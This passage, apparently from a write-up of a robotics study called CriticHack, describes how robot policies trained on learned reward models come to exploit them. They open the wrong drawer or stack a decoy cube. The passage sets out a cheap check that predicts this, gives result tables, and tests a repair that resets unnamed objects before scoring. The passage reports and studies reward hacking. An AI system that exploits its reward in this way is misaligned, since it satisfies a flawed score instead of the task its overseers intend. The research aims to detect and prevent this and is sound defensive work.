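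The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase wrong stacks if the decoy was in the second position, but not if the two cubes were swapped. With the decoy in the second position, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. With the cubes swapped, they fell from 18% to zero and success rose to 88%. The researchers also correctly predicted the result for a third arrangement, in which the decoy was sometimes blue.

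This leads to a check that needs no training:

1. Run the initial policy a few hundred times.
2. Have a simulator or a person label the successes, the wrong-object failures and the other failures.
3. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
4. Compare the average reward of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

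| Task and reward | Wrong-object failures' average reward | Competing attempts' average reward | Wrong-object rate before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, cubes swapped | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |

The check's prediction was correct in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. Each check took 120 to 512 attempts, about a tenth or less of a single training run. On the physical robot's videos, Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all of that policy's attempts, so the check would have given a warning there too.

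The hardest part is deciding which attempts to compare a failure with. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so it is compared with the overall average. In the stacking task, wrong stacks are compared only with successful stacks. The overall average in the last row was 0.34, so comparing wrong stacks with all attempts would have predicted that they would increase, but they disappeared. The user has to understand how the policy chooses between outcomes, which may be much less obvious in a task with more than two cubes.

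### Removing the reward for the wrong object

If the check predicts a problem, training more gently only slows it down. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the problem worse, because the resulting score ranked most wrong-object failures above successes.

Changing the images did work. After each simulated attempt, the program returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the frames again and gave them to the same Robometer model. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer now appeared to have opened nothing. Wrong-object failures in the drawer task had an average reward of 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, so the check predicted that these failures would not increase.

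Training on these images raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, almost the same results as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the robot stopped making incorrect stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies from ordinary Robometer training. Their success rates were about the same.

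In one control, rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. In another, withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm made the drawer policy much worse, because the initial policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

The repair needs no human labels, but it does need a simulator that can restore and edit the scene. The repair also hides damage to the objects it puts back. A robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer would lose no reward, because the glass would be upright again in the images. The repair could also wrongly reduce the reward if the robot has to move an unnamed obstacle to reach its target. *CriticHack* tested neither case.

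The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, one of them repeated on a physical robot, and each policy was trained for a single task. A general robot policy can fail in many more ways, and it may be harder to work out how those failures compete with each other. The check also requires someone to name the failure in advance, and the initial policy has to produce that failure often enough to estimate its average reward. For example, the check could not have predicted that the Reacher arm would learn to spin if the initial policy never spun.
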